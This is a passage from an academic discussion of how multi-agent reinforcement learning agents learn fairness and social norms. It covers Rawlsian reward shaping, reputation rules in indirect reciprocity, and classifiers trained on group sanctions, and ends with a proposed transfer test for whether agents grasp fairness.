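The agents also followed the definition of fairness literally. When the reward depended only on fairness, responders chose each of the three demands about equally often, including 0.8. Proposers were offering half, so a demand of 0.8 left both players with nothing. This earned the full fairness reward because the outcome was equal.

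Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, applied the philosopher John Rawls's principle that an unequal society should give priority to those who have least. Four agents gathered berries, which they could eat or throw to one another. An agent received 0.4 points if it made the worst-off agent better off, and lost 0.4 if it could have done so but didn't. Each agent's well-being was calculated from its health and its stock of berries, and every agent could observe everyone's well-being.

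In a version where some agents had richer plots than others, the worst-off agent's well-being averaged 10.82 when agents followed the principle that the worst-off come first, and 7.18 when they did not. The principle also reduced inequality from 0.20 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised total well-being from 51.50 to 59.80, but it did not significantly increase the number of berries the worst-off agent ate. Woodgate and colleagues counted a behaviour as a norm once 90% of the agents shared it. One such norm was to throw a berry when one's own health was high and a neighbour's well-being was low. The agents learned when to throw, but the principle itself was built into their reward. Both groups also earned 0.5 points for any berry they threw to another agent, so even the comparison group had a direct incentive to share.

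### Reputation rules from outside

Designers can also put the evaluation into a rule for judging agents instead of into the agents' rewards. In indirect reciprocity, agents help others who have a good reputation, even strangers. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, studied a game in which a donor can give up some reward to give a stranger a larger one. A fixed rule then gives the donor a good or bad reputation. The table shows four well-known rules.

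| What the donor does | Stern judging | Simple standing | Image scoring | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good agent | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Helps a bad agent | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a good agent | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a bad agent | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |

Smit and Santos divided the agents into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5, and allowed help within a group to be judged by a different rule from help across groups. They measured fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group. Under stern judging, agents that learned by trial and error came close to the cooperation and fairness that theory predicts. Under some other rules, they fell short even when the recipient gained ten times what the helper gave up. If members of the majority never helped anyone, cooperation within the minority was unstable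 too.

Each agent's table had only eight entries, for helping or refusing a good or bad member of either group. The researchers calculated the fairness ratio, which the agents never saw. Some rules that treated the two groups differently still led to cooperative and fair outcomes, so a fair outcome doesn't show that the rule was fair, let alone that the agents had a concept of fairness.

| Study | What the designers supplied | What the agents learned |
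|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Payoffs, and sight of both players' last choices | To offer and demand half |
| Hughes and colleagues | Penalties for having more or less than others | To clean, give, fine or destroy |
| Zhang and colleagues | A reward for equal payoffs | Which offers and demands lead to it |
| Woodgate and colleagues | A reward for helping the worst-off | When to throw berries |
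| Smit and Santos | A rule that assigns reputations | Whom to help |

### Learning what the group punishes

In the systems above, the designers either supplied an evaluation or left it out. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) left the content of the evaluation open in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Their agents could zap one another with a beam that froze the target for a while, and a second zap soon afterwards cost the target 10 points. Whenever one agent was in range of another, zapping counted as disapproval and not zapping as approval. All agents received a record of these events.

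Each agent used the record to train a classifier $\Psi$, which estimates the probability that the group would disapprove of what another agent is doing. Training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(c,z)} \Big[z \log \Psi(c) + (1-z)\log\big(1-\Psi(c)\big)\Big]$$

where $M$ is the number of opportunities to zap, $c$ is what the agent with the opportunity saw, and $z$ is 1 if it zapped and 0 if it didn't. If agents zap in eight of ten similar situations, the error is smallest when $\Psi$ is 0.8. An agent earned a bonus for zapping when its classifier gave at least 0.5, and in most experiments a penalty twice as large for zapping when the classifier gave less. It therefore had a motive to punish whatever the group punished. In earlier work that Vinitsky and colleagues cite, Köster and colleagues had used a classifier written by hand.

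One test was a game with red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone gains if the group plants a single colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. Agents also prefer eating to planting. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, so the others can spot those that eat without planting.

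Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour and earned more in total. They used zaps to punish about as often as groups without it in the berry game, and more often in a game about cleaning up pollution, so the gain must have come from a change in whom they zapped. Agents also became more likely to zap those who departed from the group's usual colour. Training each classifier only on zaps that its own agent had seen still helped, though less than training it on the full record.

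This classifier is a better candidate for an evaluative concept than anything found in the image networks, where nothing marked either end of the pleasant–unpleasant scale as the better one. Here, a high value gives the agent a reason to punish and a low value gives it a reason not to. The agents also learned from events, without a list of forbidden acts. However, the designers decided that agents should sort behaviour into approved and disapproved, and which events would count as disapproval, so the agents learned only which behaviour belongs in each class.

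### Punishment and wrongness

One objection is that the classifier tracks punishment rather than wrongness. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If agents happen to plant blue early in training and zap those who don't plant, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, and the habit persists. Planting red then counts as wrong in that group, even though half the agents prefer red berries.

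Agents also zap one another to win a contested berry. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the early classifiers may have learned something as simple as "zap an agent if it might compete with you over a visible berry". The record does not separate such zaps from reprimands, so the classifier can learn from a robbery that the victim did something wrong. It can also learn that an unpunished harm is acceptable, because every missed opportunity to zap counts as approval. If agents zap thieves in only three of ten encounters, an accurate classifier gives theft a value of 0.3 and treats it as acceptable.

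The norm can also fade. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps because, in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose and then fell if training continued. They aren't sure why. One possible reason is that once agents stop doing what the group punishes, the classifier gets no more examples of it and forgets that it was forbidden. People can go on believing that an act is wrong even when nobody around them does it.

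A defender could reply that human norm learning may begin the same way. A child told off for shouting in a library may learn that people disapprove before learning why. Vinitsky and colleagues also note that human norms can be arbitrary, inefficient or discriminatory, so a model that never acquired a bad norm would be a poor model of people. On this view, the blue berry result counts in the model's favour.

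The reply is a reasonable account of how norm learning starts, but people can later judge that a rule everyone enforces is wrong. The classifier can't, because its only evidence about an act is whether agents punished it. Woodgate and colleagues similarly criticise agents that learn norms from existing behaviour for deriving what ought to be from what is. Their remedy was to write the principle into the reward, so that the agents didn't have to learn it. To learn the difference between punished and harmful acts, an agent would need separate evidence of what the acts do to others, such as how many berries the victims have left afterwards.

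The classifier thus represents what this group permits. This is an evaluative concept in a thin sense, better described as "forbidden here" than as "wrong" or "unfair".

### A test with unfamiliar cases

None of these studies describes probing the internal activity of an agent's network for fairness. Zhang and colleagues came closest when they compared entries in the payoff and fairness tables, but the designers had fixed what those entries meant. A probe on the agents with guilt or envy would need careful controls, because the network receives all the agents' rewards as inputs, and a linear probe could read the differences between those rewards from the inputs alone.

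A transfer test would be more informative. Suppose two agents gather 12 chips and one then proposes how to divide them. When they train on this game, both always do equal work and the chips are worth the same to both. In other training games, the agents learn that a chip can be worth more to one agent than to another, and they see agents do unequal amounts of work. The test introduces these differences into the division game for the first time, with learning switched off. The table shows how many chips the proposer would offer.

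| New case | Habit of offering half the chips | Equal payoffs | Payoffs in proportion to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal work, chips worth the same to both | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Equal work, each chip worth twice as much to the responder | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Proposer gathered nine of the 12 chips, worth the same to both | 6 | 6 | 3 |

A proposer might still offer four chips because it expects the responder to accept four. Researchers could rule this out with an observer that gains nothing from the split. They would train it only on familiar cases to predict which divisions a group punishes, then test it on an even division of chips from each of the last two rows. An observer relying on habit would predict no punishment in either case. One that had learned to compare payoffs would predict punishment only when the chips are worth more to the responder, and one that also took account of work would predict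 it in both cases.

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents could take a simpler version of this test. Researchers would change the colours so that agents turn grey when they plant and bright when they eat. The published classifier uses only a single frame, so it would probably still condemn grey agents, even though they would now be the ones doing the work. A classifier given the preceding minute or so would have the information needed to tell workers from free-riders. If it were trained with the old colours and, after the change, still condemned agents that eat without planting, it would have learned something about free-riding that doesn't depend on colour.
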